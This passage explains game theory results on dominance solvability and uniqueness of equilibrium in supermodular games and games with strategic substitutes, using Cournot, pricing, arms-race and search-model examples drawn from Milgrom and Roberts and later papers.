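Suppose the price is again 12 minus total output. Each of the three firms does best by subtracting the others' output from 12 and producing half of what remains, or zero if nothing remains. In the only equilibrium, each firm produces 3. But if all three start at 0 and revise simultaneously, each raises its output to 6. The other two firms' output then totals 12, so each firm cuts its own to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

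Elimination also fails to isolate the equilibrium. The first round removes outputs above 6, because a firm earns more by producing 6 than any higher output, whatever the others do. Every output q from 0 to 6 is a best response when the others produce a total of 12 − 2q, which they can do without exceeding 6 each, so elimination stops at [0, 6].

Reordering the strategies can't make this game satisfy Milgrom and Roberts's conditions. If it did, the game would be dominance solvable, because it has a unique equilibrium. But dominance doesn't depend on how strategies are ordered, so eliminating dominated strategies would still stop at [0, 6].

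The firms do reach the equilibrium if they take turns. Starting from 0, they choose 6, 3 and 1.5 in the first round, then 3.75, about 3.38 and about 2.44 in the second, and continue towards 3. They converge because the game, like the price game, has a potential. The timing of revisions determines whether play converges here, whereas in a supermodular game with one equilibrium it doesn't affect where play ends up.

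### A test for strategic substitutes

*A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (Zimper, 2007) shows that a game with strategic substitutes is dominance solvable if and only if its joint best-response function, applied twice, has a unique fixed point. Zimper uses this stronger condition in place of uniqueness of equilibrium.

When best responses fall as other players' strategies rise, the new upper bound is the best response to the old lower bound, and the new lower bound is the best response to the old upper bound. If best responses are continuous, the limits a and b satisfy b = R(a) and a = R(b), so R(R(a)) = a and R(R(b)) = b. If R applied twice has only one fixed point, the two limits coincide. Conversely, if R(R(x)) = x, the strategies in x are best responses to those in R(x), which are best responses to those in x, so elimination can't remove any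 of them. A dominance-solvable game can therefore have only one such x.

For the two Cournot firms, applying R twice turns an output of q into 3 + q/4, and the only fixed point is 4 for each firm. For three firms each producing the same output q between 0 and 6, R gives 6 − q, and applying it again gives q. Every common output in that range is therefore a fixed point of R applied twice, so the test fails.

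A game with three firms can still be dominance solvable. Suppose each firm has a cost of q²/2, so each additional unit costs more to produce than the last. Each firm's best response is then a third of the difference between 12 and the other firms' total output. At a common output q, R gives 4 − 2q/3, and applying it twice gives 4/3 + 4q/9. The only fixed point of R applied twice is 2.4 for each firm, even if outputs are allowed to differ, so the game is dominance solvable. Zimper's *Dominance-solvable lattice games* gives conditions that cover both complements and substitutes and applies them to Cournot competition with any number of firms.

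Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni (2009), in *Expectational coordination in simple economic contexts*, obtain a similar result for economies with so many participants that none can noticeably affect the total. In one example, farmers must decide how much to grow before they know the price. Suppose the price is 12 − Q, where Q is total output, scaled to equal average output per farmer. If growing q costs a farmer q², farmers who expect Q each produce 6 − Q/2. An expectation of 0 leads to output of 6, an expectation of 6 leads to 3, then 4.5, and so on towards the equilibrium of 4. If the cost is only q²/2, they each produce 12 − Q. The equilibrium is then 6, but an expectation of 0 leads to output of 12, and an expectation of 12 leads back to 0.

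Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni show that reasoning leads to the equilibrium if the response to expected totals has no cycle of length two. This holds whether farmers all have the same expectation, have different ones or are uncertain. When such cycles exist, these three assumptions can lead to different sets of possible outcomes. Under strategic complementarity, they all lead to the same outcome if the equilibrium is unique.

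### When some responses rise and others fall

*Rationalizability and learning in games with strategic heterogeneity* (Barthel and Hoffmann, 2017) covers games in which some players' best responses rise when any opponent's strategy rises, while the remaining players' best responses fall. In one example, firm 1 chooses its output and firm 2 chooses its price. Firm 1's best response is 25 + p₂/3, because a higher price from firm 2 leaves more demand for firm 1. Firm 2's best response is 42 − q₁/4, because more output from firm 1 forces firm 2 to charge less.

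In each round of elimination, the upper bound on firm 1's output is its best response to firm 2's highest remaining price, while the upper bound on firm 2's price is its best response to firm 1's lowest remaining output.

| Rounds completed | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 168 | 0 to 429 |
| 1 | 25 to 168 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 25 to 39 | 0 to 35.75 |
| 3 | 25 to 36.92 | 32.25 to 35.75 |
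| 4 | 35.75 to 36.92 | 32.77 to 35.75 |

The bounds converge to an output of 36 and a price of 33. Barthel and Hoffmann prove that a game in this class is dominance solvable if and only if every adaptive dynamic converges. Milgrom and Roberts define adaptive dynamics broadly, as learning processes in which each player's choices are eventually justified by the other players' recent play.

In these games, a unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee dominance solvability. Barthel and Hoffmann's counterexample is a game between a potential criminal, who chooses the probability p₁ of committing a crime, and an inspector, who chooses the probability p₂ of checking. In a version with simple numbers, the criminal gets p₁(1 − 2p₂) and the inspector gets p₂(2p₁ − 1). The only equilibrium is for both to choose 1/2. But if the criminal expects no inspection, he commits the crime with certainty. The inspector's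 best response is then to check with certainty, which deters the crime and leaves the inspector no reason to check. Eliminating dominated strategies removes nothing, and simultaneous best responses can cycle forever through the four profiles in which each probability is 0 or 1.

A player's best response may also rise with some opponents' strategies and fall with others'. Barthel and Hoffmann discuss a network in which players want to do more when those linked to them do more, and less when anyone else does more. If the players form two groups, with everyone linked within each group and no links between groups, reversing the order for one group makes the game supermodular. Cournot duopoly is similar, with one firm in each group. Three Cournot firms can't be split this way, because two of them would share a group and their outputs are substitutes.

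### Only comparisons matter

Increasing differences depend on the size of payoff differences, but dominance by a pure strategy and best responses to pure strategies depend only on which payoff is larger. Milgrom and Roberts therefore note that their results also apply to games that become supermodular when an increasing function, such as the logarithm, transforms the payoffs. One of their examples is Reinganum's model of firms racing to patent an innovation.

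Suppose firm 1 has a unit cost of 1 and demand of p₂/p₁², so its profit is (p₁ − 1)p₂/p₁². It earns p₂/4 by charging 2 and 2p₂/9 by charging 3. Raising the price from 2 to 3 therefore costs the firm p₂/36, and the loss grows with the rival's price. This violates increasing differences, even though the best response is always 2. The logarithm of profit is

log(p₁ − 1) − 2 log p₁ + log p₂,

which has a cross-partial of zero. A rise in the rival's price multiplies profit by the same factor at every price firm 1 might charge, so it doesn't affect which price is best.

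More generally, a firm's log profit is its log margin plus its log demand, and only demand depends on rivals' prices. Milgrom and Roberts show that the transformed game is supermodular if the elasticity of demand doesn't rise when rivals raise their prices. This elasticity is the percentage fall in sales when the firm raises its own price by 1%. Linear demand satisfies the condition, and so do several other standard forms, including logit, which economists often use to model choices between brands. In many of these cases the equilibrium is also unique, so the original price game is dominance solvable.

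Transforming the payoffs can change the mixed equilibria. In the coordination game's mixed equilibrium, each firm picks the new standard with probability 2/5. Squaring the payoffs changes this probability to 4/13. The bounds stay the same because squaring nonnegative payoffs doesn't affect which pure strategies dominate others, and a mixed equilibrium of either game uses only strategies that survive elimination.

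### Conditions that use only comparisons

In 1994, Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon replaced supermodularity and increasing differences with conditions that depend only on the ranking of payoffs. Barthel and Hoffmann state them as follows.

- A function f is quasi-supermodular if, whenever the step up from the meet x ∧ y to x doesn't lower f, the step up from y to the join x ∨ y doesn't lower it either, and whenever the first step strictly raises f, so does the second.
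- A payoff f(x, y) has the single-crossing property if, for x > x′ and y > y′, f(x, y′) ≥ f(x′, y′) implies f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y), and the same holds with > in place of ≥ on both sides.

Single crossing means that if a higher strategy is worth choosing against low play by the others, it is also worth choosing against high play. The gain from choosing the higher strategy doesn't have to grow as the others play higher.

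These conditions are enough to prove the lemma about a single round of elimination. Let t be the top of the others' remaining strategies, let h be the highest best response to t, and let z be a strategy that isn't at or below h. The join h ∨ z is strictly above h, so it does worse than h against t. If z did at least as well as the meet h ∧ z against t, quasi-supermodularity would make the join do at least as well as h, which it doesn't. So z does worse than the meet against t. If z did at least as well as the meet against some lower play by the others, single crossing would make z do at least as well as the meet against t, which it doesn't. The meet therefore strictly dominates z.

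Adding two payoffs that satisfy the weaker conditions may produce one that doesn't. Suppose the firm with demand p₂/p₁² can charge only 2 or 3, and must charge the same price in a second market where it has no rival. In the second market, a price of 3 earns 1/12 more than a price of 2. Single crossing holds in each market separately. But the total gain from charging 3 instead of 2 is 1/12 − p₂/36, which is positive when p₂ is below 3 and negative when it is above 3, so the firm cuts its price from 3 to 2 when its rival's price rises past 3.

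Adding payoff functions preserves supermodularity and increasing differences, but it may not preserve the ordinal conditions. Milgrom and Roberts rely on supermodularity being preserved in the arms race, where payoffs add up over the years. This also matters when players have private information, because expected payoffs are weighted sums. Milgrom and Roberts cite a result by Vives that if players are uncertain which of several supermodular games they are playing, and each has private information about it, the game as a whole is still supermodular.

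*Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games* (Sobel, 2019) extends the elimination result to games that satisfy interval dominance, an even weaker condition from Quah and Strulovici. Interval dominance requires the single-crossing implication for x and x′ only when, against the low play, x does at least as well as every strategy between x′ and x. Suppose that efforts of 0, 1 and 2 earn 0, 2 and 1 against low play by the others, and 0, 2 and −1 against high play. Single crossing fails because an effort of 2 beats 0 only against low play. Interval dominance still holds because 1 beats 2 in both cases, so the comparison between 2 and 0 never affects the player's choice. Sobel calls the extension small and offers no economic application where it gives a new insight.

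Sobel's version also requires only upper semicontinuity in the other players' strategies, which is too weak when strategy sets are infinite. We can build a counterexample from the discontinuous game in which elimination stalls at 1/2 by giving each player an extra payoff of 1 whenever the other chooses at most 1/2. This bonus doesn't depend on a player's own choice, so it doesn't change which strategies are dominated, and elimination still stalls at 1/2, which isn't an equilibrium. But payoffs now jump up instead of down as the other player's choice falls to 1/2, so they are upper semicontinuous. The theorem holds under the order continuity in Milgrom and Roberts's condition A2.

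Strategy sets also don't have to be lattices. Che and colleagues require only that each set be compact and have a largest and a smallest element. The set containing (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3) qualifies, although (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no join in it, because neither of their upper bounds (2, 1) and (1, 2) is below the other. Under suitably generalized payoff conditions, Che and colleagues obtain a largest and a smallest pure equilibrium. They also extend the theory to trembling-hand perfect equilibria, which are limits of equilibria in which players make every possible mistake with a small probability.

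### Removing weakly dominated strategies

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Sobel uses this example to show that removing weakly dominated strategies can tighten the bounds.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: U | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: M | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1: D | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is supermodular if the strategies are ordered U > M > D and L > R. Its pure equilibria are (U, L) and (D, R), and no strategy is strictly dominated. But M weakly dominates D, since it does better against L and equally well against R. Once D is removed, L is better than R for player 2 against both U and M, and player 1 then chooses U, so only (U, L) survives. Best-response play that starts at (D, R) can still stay there, because D is one of player 1's best responses to R.

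In the original argument, the lower bound is a player's lowest best response to the other players' lowest strategies. Sobel uses the highest best response instead. It does at least as well as the other best responses when the other players choose their lowest strategies and, by complementarity, when they choose any higher ones. If a lower strategy gives the same payoffs against everything that remains, that strategy becomes the bound. In finite games, the largest strategies that survive this process still form an equilibrium, and so do the smallest.

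Finiteness matters because a strategy may become weakly dominated only in the limit. *Iterative Weak Dominance and Interval-Dominance Supermodular Games* (Sobel 2017), an earlier draft, gives an example with three players. Player 1 chooses x₁ from 0 to 1 and receives x₁(x₂ − 1). The upper bound on player 2's choice starts at 2 and falls towards 1 without reaching it. In every finite round, player 2 might still choose more than 1, in which case player 1 does best by choosing 1. In the limit, player 2 chooses at most 1, so 0 weakly dominates 1 for player 1.

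The result of removing weakly dominated strategies can also depend on the order of removal, unlike with strict dominance. Sobel cites a condition from Marx and Swinkels under which the order makes no essential difference: whenever one player is indifferent between two of her strategies, given the others' play, all the other players must be indifferent between them too.

Sobel applies similar arguments to games of cheap talk, in which one player sends costless messages to another. These games always have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. Under a monotonicity assumption, removing weakly dominated strategies eliminates the babbling equilibrium if an informative one exists.

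### Can some order always be found?

Echenique uses a looser definition of complementarities than Milgrom and Roberts, and asks which games have them under some order. The order is on strategy profiles, and it must make the set of profiles a lattice and joint best responses increasing. It need not come from separate rankings of each player's strategies.

In a finite game with unique best responses and one pure equilibrium, such an order exists exactly when simultaneous play has no cycles. In his proof, Echenique builds the order by ranking profiles higher the fewer rounds of play they need to reach the equilibrium. If two profiles need the same number of rounds, he ranks them in the same order as the profiles they lead to, and breaks any remaining ties arbitrarily. Each round reduces the number of rounds left by one until it reaches zero, so play preserves the order.

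For example, suppose player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 can play safe and get 2, or guess player 2's choice and get 3 if the guess is correct and 0 if not. Player 2 gets 1 for choosing left when player 1 plays safe or right when player 1 guesses, and 0 otherwise.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: safe | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1: guess left | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: guess right | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

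The only pure equilibrium is (guess right, right). The next table ranks the profiles from lowest to highest using Echenique's construction.

| Profile | Next profile | Rounds to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| (safe, left) | (guess left, left) | 3 |
| (safe, right) | (guess right, left) | 3 |
| (guess left, left) | (guess left, right) | 2 |
| (guess right, left) | (guess left, right) | 2 |
| (guess left, right) | (guess right, right) | 1 |
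| (guess right, right) | (guess right, right) | 0 |

The profiles in the second column never go down the ranking as we read from top to bottom, so best responses are increasing.

Echenique's result only partly carries over to games where players sometimes have several best responses. The absence of cycles still guarantees an order if each set of best responses is finite, but such an order doesn't rule out cycles, because it makes only some best responses rise. To rule them out, Echenique assumes that the order ranks all profiles, that whole sets of best responses rise in the strong set order, and that the equilibrium is the only best response to itself. Echenique doesn't extend the characterization to infinite games with several best responses.

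In infinite games, play can fail to converge even when there are no cycles. For example, a function that rotates a disc by an irrational fraction of a full turn fixes only the centre. Every other point keeps moving without ever returning to its starting place or getting closer to the centre. The rotation is still increasing under some order, by Echenique's theorem. This doesn't contradict Milgrom and Roberts, because that order has no connection to distance on the disc and need not satisfy their completeness and continuity conditions. An increasing function can even have a cycle if its lattice is incomplete.

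If a game has two or more pure equilibria, its strategy profiles can always be ordered so that best responses are increasing. Echenique makes one equilibrium the lowest profile and another the highest, and leaves the rest unranked against one another. This order is a complete lattice with the same shape as Kandori's example. Best responses are increasing because the lowest and highest profiles are each a best response to themselves.

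Suppose three witnesses to an accident each decide whether to call an ambulance. Each gets 3 if anyone calls, minus 1 if they call themselves. The pure equilibria are the three profiles in which exactly one person calls. The witnesses' calls are strategic substitutes, so reversing the order of some witnesses' strategies can't make the game supermodular, for the same reason as with three Cournot firms. Echenique's order still exists. It could put "only the first witness calls" at the bottom and "only the second witness calls" at the top, but this doesn't help us predict who will call.

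Echenique also proves that almost every game with two players and two strategies each either has no pure equilibrium, like matching pennies, or has complementarities under some order. The exceptions involve ties between payoffs. In a revision circulated in December 2001, Echenique adds that almost all finite two-player games with an ordinal potential also have complementarities under some order. An ordinal potential is a function that rises exactly when the player who switches strategies gains.

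### What complementarity predicts by itself

Echenique concludes that "complementarities alone do not possess important predictive power". If a game has several equilibria, an order that puts one at the bottom and another at the top gives bounds that include every profile, so they rule nothing out. In some games, such as the coordination game, no suitable order gives tighter bounds. Simultaneous best responses there swap (old, new) and (new, old). If one of these profiles were below the other, increasing best responses would also put it above the other, so the two must be unranked. Their meet and join must then be the two equilibria, so any suitable order puts one equilibrium at the bottom and the other at the top.

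The guessing game shows that rising best responses are also too weak when the pure equilibrium is unique. Best responses rise if we rank left below right for player 2, and safe below guessing left below guessing right for player 1. Best-response play always reaches the pure equilibrium within three rounds. But elimination removes nothing, because each strategy is a best response to some belief. Player 1 does best to guess if player 2's choice is certain, and to play safe if left and right are equally likely. Player 2 prefers left if player 1 plays safe and right if player 1 guesses. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 is equally likely to play safe or guess left, and player 2 chooses left with probability 2/3.

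The elimination argument fails because player 1's payoffs don't satisfy single crossing under this ranking. Guessing left beats playing safe when player 2 chooses left, but not when player 2 chooses right. No other ranking can make the game supermodular, because a supermodular game with a unique pure equilibrium is dominance solvable, and this game isn't. Rising best responses are enough to bound best-response play, but the bounds on rationalizable strategies and mixed equilibria also require conditions on the payoffs of strategies that aren't best responses.

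Complementarity under a particular order can still be informative when there are several equilibria. In the search model, the usual order of efforts lets elimination rule out everything above the larger equilibrium. An order that put one equilibrium at each end and left everything else unranked would also be compatible with best responses, but it would rule out nothing. Echenique compares complementarity to compactness, which mathematicians can give to most spaces but which is still useful when combined with other structure.

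Observed changes in behaviour also limit the choice of order. Suppose the equilibrium moves from e to e′ after a policy change, and an economist wants to explain this by saying the policy raised everyone's best responses. The order must then put e′ above e, and no profile's best response may fall. Echenique shows that this is sometimes impossible. If the best response to some profile x was e′ before the change and e afterwards, it has fallen, so no order can support the explanation.

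## When does a supermodular game have only one equilibrium?

A supermodular game has only one equilibrium if the players respond weakly enough to one another. It can also have only one when they respond strongly, if their responses level off as the other players' strategies rise and each player would choose a higher strategy when everyone is playing their lowest. Complementarity alone guarantees neither condition, so the coordination game can have two pure equilibria.

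### The dominant diagonal

The second derivative of a player's payoff in her own strategy has no effect on whether a game is supermodular, but it often decides how many equilibria there are. Suppose there are finitely many players, each strategy is a single number from a closed interval, and payoffs are smooth. The game has a dominant diagonal if, for every player n and at every strategy profile,

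∂²fₙ/∂xₙ² + Σₘ ∂²fₙ/∂xₙ∂xₘ < 0,

where the sum runs over all the other players m. The name refers to the matrix of these second derivatives, in which each player has a row and her own second derivative lies on the diagonal. The left side is the rate at which player n's marginal payoff changes when all players raise their strategies together by the same amount. Complementarity pushes her marginal payoff up, and the condition requires her own second derivative to pull it down by more.

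Milgrom and Roberts prove that a supermodular game with a dominant diagonal has only one pure equilibrium. If it had several, there would be a smallest one, x, and a largest one, z. Let n be the player whose strategies in x and z differ most, and let d be that difference. At z, player n could lower her strategy, so her marginal payoff there can't be negative. At x she could raise it, so her marginal payoff there can't be positive. Her marginal payoff therefore can't be lower at z than at x. But the change along the straight line from x to z is

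∫₀¹ [(zₙ − xₙ) ∂²fₙ/∂xₙ² + Σₘ (zₘ − xₘ) ∂²fₙ/∂xₙ∂xₘ] dt,

with the derivatives taken at x + t(z − x). The first difference is d, the others are at most d, and no cross-partial is negative. The expression in brackets is therefore at most d times the left side of the dominant diagonal condition, so it is negative all along the line. This is a contradiction.

The proof uses complementarity to guarantee that the two equilibria are ranked, so all strategies move in the same direction between them, and that the cross-partials are nonnegative.

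In the price game, the own second derivative is −4 and the cross-partial is 1. Their sum is −3 at every pair of prices, so (4, 4) is the only equilibrium. In other games, the equilibrium can still be unique if the condition fails at some profiles, because the proof uses the condition only between the smallest and largest equilibria. An analyst can first eliminate dominated strategies for a few rounds and then check the condition on the remaining interval.

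### Price competition with logit and CES demand

Milgrom and Roberts apply the condition to two standard models of demand, using the logarithm of profit as the payoff. In the logit model, firm n's share of the customers is

Dₙ = kₙe^(−λpₙ) / Σⱼ kⱼe^(−λpⱼ),

where kₙ measures the appeal of its product and λ > 0 measures how sensitive customers are to price. If the firm's unit cost is cₙ, its marginal log profit is

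1/(pₙ − cₙ) − λ(1 − Dₙ).

When all firms raise their prices by the same amount, their market shares don't change. In the derivative of a firm's log profit, only the first term, 1/(pₙ − cₙ), changes, and it falls at the rate 1/(pₙ − cₙ)². The own second derivative and the cross-partials therefore add up to −1/(pₙ − cₙ)², which is negative however many firms there are. For example, suppose two equally attractive firms have unit costs of 1, and λ is 1. In the only equilibrium, both charge 3. At those prices, the own second derivative is −1/2 and the cross-partial is 1/4, so they add up to −1/4.

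CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. In this model, customers divide a fixed budget y among the products, and firm n sells

Dₙ = ypₙ^(r−1) / Σⱼ pⱼ^r,

where r is negative. Here the shares of spending stay the same when all prices rise by the same percentage, so Milgrom and Roberts use the logarithm of price as the strategy. The marginal log profit is then pₙ/(pₙ − cₙ) plus terms that depend only on the firm's share of spending. A common percentage increase in prices lowers pₙ/(pₙ − cₙ). If the unit cost is 1, for instance, it falls from 2 to 1.5 as the price rises from 2 to 3. The dominant diagonal therefore holds again.

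Changing the units of a strategy in this way can't create or remove equilibria, and it doesn't affect supermodularity as long as it preserves the order. But it can change whether the dominant diagonal condition holds, so an analyst who can't prove uniqueness in one set of units may be able to in another.

Milgrom and Roberts report that the equilibrium is also unique with linear demand, and with translog demand (where log demand is quadratic in log prices) if the coefficients satisfy further restrictions. The logit result extends to firms that each sell several products. Vives and Vravosinos note that with multiproduct firms the equilibrium is still unique and best responses still increase, even though neither profit nor its logarithm is supermodular in a firm's own prices.

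### Contraction and the spectral radius

A dominant diagonal limits how strongly players respond to one another. Since no cross-partial is negative, the own second derivative must be, so each player has a single best response. As long as that response isn't at an end of her interval, a small rise in player m's strategy raises it at the rate

−(∂²fₙ/∂xₙ∂xₘ) / (∂²fₙ/∂xₙ²).

The dominant diagonal makes these rates add up to less than 1 for each player. Strategies lie in closed, bounded intervals, so the total never exceeds some number c below 1. If none of the others' strategies changes by more than d, a player's best response changes by at most cd. The joint best-response function therefore brings any two profiles closer together by at least a fixed factor. Such a function is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point. In the price game, c is 1/4.

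Best responses are also a contraction in games with substitutes if the dominant diagonal condition holds with the absolute values of the cross-partials. Gabay and Moulin gave a uniqueness theorem of this kind in 1980. In the Cournot game with three firms and no costs, each firm's own second derivative is −2 and its two cross-partials are −1 each. The absolute values of the cross-partials add up to 2, so the condition just fails. With a cost of q²/2, which makes the game dominance solvable, the own second derivative is −3 and the condition holds.

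Milgrom and Roberts mention that Moulin (1984) and Bernheim (1984) studied how dominance solvability relates to the stability of best-response play in a class of smooth games that includes Cournot competition. In a supermodular game, a unique equilibrium guarantees both properties, so contraction is useful mainly for proving uniqueness. *A contraction principle for finite global games* (Mathevet, 2010) shows that private information can also produce a contraction by weakening complementarities.

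When best responses are linear, a weaker condition than the dominant diagonal is enough. Write them as x = a + Gx, where x lists the players' strategies, a lists their best responses when everyone else chooses 0, and the entry gₙₘ of the matrix G is the amount by which player n raises her strategy when player m raises hers by 1. Complementarity means that no entry is negative. The dominant diagonal requires each row of G to add up to less than 1. The weaker condition is that the spectral radius of G, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The powers G², G³ and so on then shrink to zero. If x and y are both equilibria, subtracting one equation from the other gives

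x − y = G(x − y) = G²(x − y) = … = Gᵏ(x − y),

and the last expression approaches zero as k grows, so x and y must be equal. Upper and lower limits on strategies don't affect the conclusion. Cutting two numbers off at the same limits can't move them further apart, so |x − y| ≤ G|x − y| in every component, and repeating the step again forces the difference to zero.

Suppose one player has four friends who each know only her, and each player's best response rises by 0.3 when one friend's strategy rises by 1. The central player's row adds up to 1.2, so the dominant diagonal condition fails. If all four friends raise their strategies by 1, she raises hers by 1.2. But each friend responds only to her, and so raises his strategy by just 0.36 in the next round. Every two rounds multiply the change by 0.36, so the spectral radius is the square root of 0.36, which is 0.6.

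The dominant diagonal condition also holds in this game if we measure the central player's strategy in units twice as large. Her row then sums to 0.6, as does each friend's. In general, the spectral radius of a matrix with no negative entries is below 1 exactly when some choice of units makes every row sum to less than 1.

### Strong responses with an upper limit

A spectral radius below 1 isn't necessary for uniqueness. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 10 and receive −(x − 1 − 1.5y)²/2, where x is the player's own choice and y is the other's. The best response is 1 + 1.5y, or 10 if that is smaller, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose 10. Yet the spectral radius is 1.5, and the payoff's second derivative in x and its cross-partial in x and y add up to +0.5 everywhere.

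Yet (10, 10) is the only equilibrium. The smallest equilibrium of a symmetric supermodular game is symmetric, and at any common choice below 10 each player would rather choose more, so no equilibrium is smaller than (10, 10). Elimination leaves the upper bound at 10, while the strong responses raise the lower bound from 0 to 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and finally 10, the limit on choices.

If the 1 in the best response were replaced by 0, a player who expected 0 from the other would also choose 0, and (0, 0) would be a second equilibrium.

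The upper limit on strategies also matters, because without one, strong responses in a game with linear complements lead to no equilibrium rather than several. Suppose all components of a are positive and strategies can be any numbers from 0 upwards. In an equilibrium, Gx = x − a, which is less than x in every component. If we measure each strategy in units of its equilibrium level, every row of G then adds up to less than 1, so an equilibrium exists only if the spectral radius of G is below 1.

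In *Network Games under Strategic Complementarities* (2012), Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan show that games of this kind have a unique equilibrium on any network if actions have an upper limit. They also find that when network effects are large, a more central player doesn't always do more, and players may stop affecting one another. At (10, 10), for example, a player whose best response rose slightly would still choose 10, and so would the other.

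### One symmetric equilibrium

A symmetric supermodular game has only one equilibrium if it has only one symmetric equilibrium. Let m(x) be a player's marginal payoff when everyone, including her, chooses x. A common choice strictly between the lowest and highest strategies can be an equilibrium only if m(x) = 0. If m is positive at the lowest strategy and negative at the highest, neither of those is an equilibrium. Since a symmetric supermodular game always has a symmetric pure equilibrium, a single solution of m(x) = 0 must then be the only equilibrium, and we don't need to check separately that it maximizes each player's payoff.

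In the arms race, m(x) = B′(0) − C′(x). The curvature of the benefit B drops out because the gap between two countries stays the same when both add the same number of weapons. It also drops out of the dominant diagonal condition, since a country's own second derivative is B″ − C″ and its cross-partial is −B″, which add up to −C″. That condition therefore holds if marginal cost rises everywhere. The symmetric shortcut also allows marginal cost to fall over some range, as long as it equals B′(0) at only one level of arms and the two end points aren't equilibria.

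The shortcut is especially useful in the race over infinitely many years, where a strategy has infinitely many components. Let β be the weight a country puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's, and let δ be the fraction of weapons that wears out each year. A weapon bought now adds B′(0) this year, β(1 − δ)B′(0) next year, and so on. Adding these up, Milgrom and Roberts find that investment I in every year of a symmetric equilibrium must satisfy

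C′(I) = B′(0) / [1 − β(1 − δ)].

The right side is the same every year and marginal cost rises with investment, so only one level of investment solves the equation, and it is the same every year. For example, if β is 0.9, δ is 0.1, B′(0) is 1 and investment costs I², each country invests about 2.63 a year. Each country's stock climbs towards about 26, where new weapons only replace those that wear out.

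### Best responses that level off

The function √y has infinite slope at 0, so it isn't a contraction, but its only positive fixed point is 1. *Uniqueness of Positive Fixed Points for Increasing Concave Functions on Rn* (Kennan, 2001) extends this to functions of several variables. Suppose f is strictly increasing and strictly concave, f(0) = 0, and there are positive points a and b with f(a) > a and f(b) < b. Then f has exactly one fixed point whose components are all positive.

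To see why there can't be two, suppose x and y are different positive fixed points and y has at least one component larger than the corresponding component of x. Shrink y towards 0 until it is just at or below x, so that ty ≤ x for some t below 1, with tyᵢ = xᵢ for some i. Then

xᵢ = fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(ty) > tfᵢ(y) + (1 − t)fᵢ(0) ≥ tyᵢ = xᵢ,

which is impossible. The first inequality holds because f is increasing, and the second because it is strictly concave. Nothing in the argument limits the slope of f. If f is the joint best-response function, however, f(0) = 0 makes (0, …, 0) an equilibrium too, so the game still has two.

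Zero is not an equilibrium if every player's best response to zero is positive. Ordinary concavity is then enough for uniqueness, because the term (1 − t)fᵢ(0) makes the last inequality in the chain strict. This covers the players limited to 10, since the smaller of 1 + 1.5y and 10 is a concave function of y. For the same reason, adding an upper limit gives a unique equilibrium on any network of players with positive best responses to zero. In the published version of their study, Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan (2014) prove uniqueness for all concave best responses and some that aren't concave. Marinacci and Montrucchio (2017), in *Unique Tarski Fixed Points*, give more general conditions under which a nondecreasing function has only one fixed point.

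Concavity of best responses is awkward to check directly because the best responses must be found first. The dominant diagonal and the symmetric shortcut use only derivatives of payoffs. *Nash equilibrium uniqueness in nice games with isotone best replies* (Ceparano and Quartieri, 2015) gives a concavity test that does too. In a "nice" game, each strategy is a number from a closed interval, and each player's payoff rises up to her best response and falls after it. "Isotone" best replies are nondecreasing. If payoffs are smooth and strategies have an upper limit, there is exactly one equilibrium when each player's marginal payoff meets three conditions.

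- If it is positive against some play by the others, it isn't negative against higher play.
- If it is at least zero at two ranked profiles, it is at least zero everywhere on the straight line between them.
- It is positive for every player when all players choose their lowest strategies.

The first condition makes best responses nondecreasing. The second concerns the profiles where a player's marginal payoff is at least zero, which are those where her strategy is at or below her best response. These profiles form the region under her best-response curve, and if the curve is concave, that region contains the line segment between any two of its points. Only segments between ranked profiles matter, because the points 0, ty and y in the argument above are ranked. A player may therefore respond to two others with y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂, which isn't concave overall but is concave along every line on which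 neither y₁ nor y₂ falls. The third condition means that when everyone else plays their lowest strategy, each player's best response is higher than her own lowest strategy.

Ceparano and Quartieri illustrate the difference from the dominant diagonal with a game in which two players choose numbers from 0 to 1 and each receives

4x + 4xy − 8x³.

The marginal payoff is 4 + 4y − 24x², which meets all three conditions, and the only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2). The own second derivative is −48x and the cross-partial is 4, so the dominant diagonal condition fails when x is 1/12 or less. The example separates the two theorems only narrowly, because one round of elimination leaves choices between about 0.41 and 0.58, where the dominant diagonal condition always holds.

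The difference between them is clearer in the game with choices up to 10. This game meets Ceparano and Quartieri's three conditions, but the own second derivative and the cross-partial add up to +0.5 at every profile, so eliminating choices doesn't help until only (10, 10) is left. Two older uniqueness theorems, by Rosen and Karamardian, don't cover the game either. Ceparano and Quartieri show that in a symmetric game both theorems require m(x) to fall as x rises, but here m(x) = 1 + 0.5x, which increases with x.

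The same approach shows that the equilibrium is also unique when best responses are convex instead of concave, if no player's best response to the others' highest strategies is her own highest strategy. For example, suppose two players choose numbers from 0 to 1 and each player's best response to y is 0.9y³. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), even though the slope of the best response reaches 2.7.

### Why the search model has several equilibria

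In the general form of Milgrom and Roberts's search model, which they base on work by Peter Diamond, N traders look for partners, and one who makes effort x receives αx times the total effort of the others, minus a cost C(x). If cost rises with effort, it is always an equilibrium for nobody to search. If C is also smooth and convex, any positive effort E that solves

α(N − 1)E = C′(E)

is another symmetric equilibrium. The left side is the gain from a little more effort when all the others choose E, and the right side is its cost. The number of equilibria therefore depends on how often the marginal cost curve meets a straight line through the origin. The next table shows four cases with two traders, α = 1 and a maximum effort of 4.

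| Cost of effort x | Own second derivative plus cross-partial | Symmetric equilibrium efforts |
|---|---|---|
| x² | −1 | 0 |
| x²/4 | 1/2 | 0 and 4 |
| x³/3 | 1 − 2x | 0 and 1 |
| x⁴/8 − x³/2 + x² | −1 + 3x − 1.5x² | 0, 1 and 2 |

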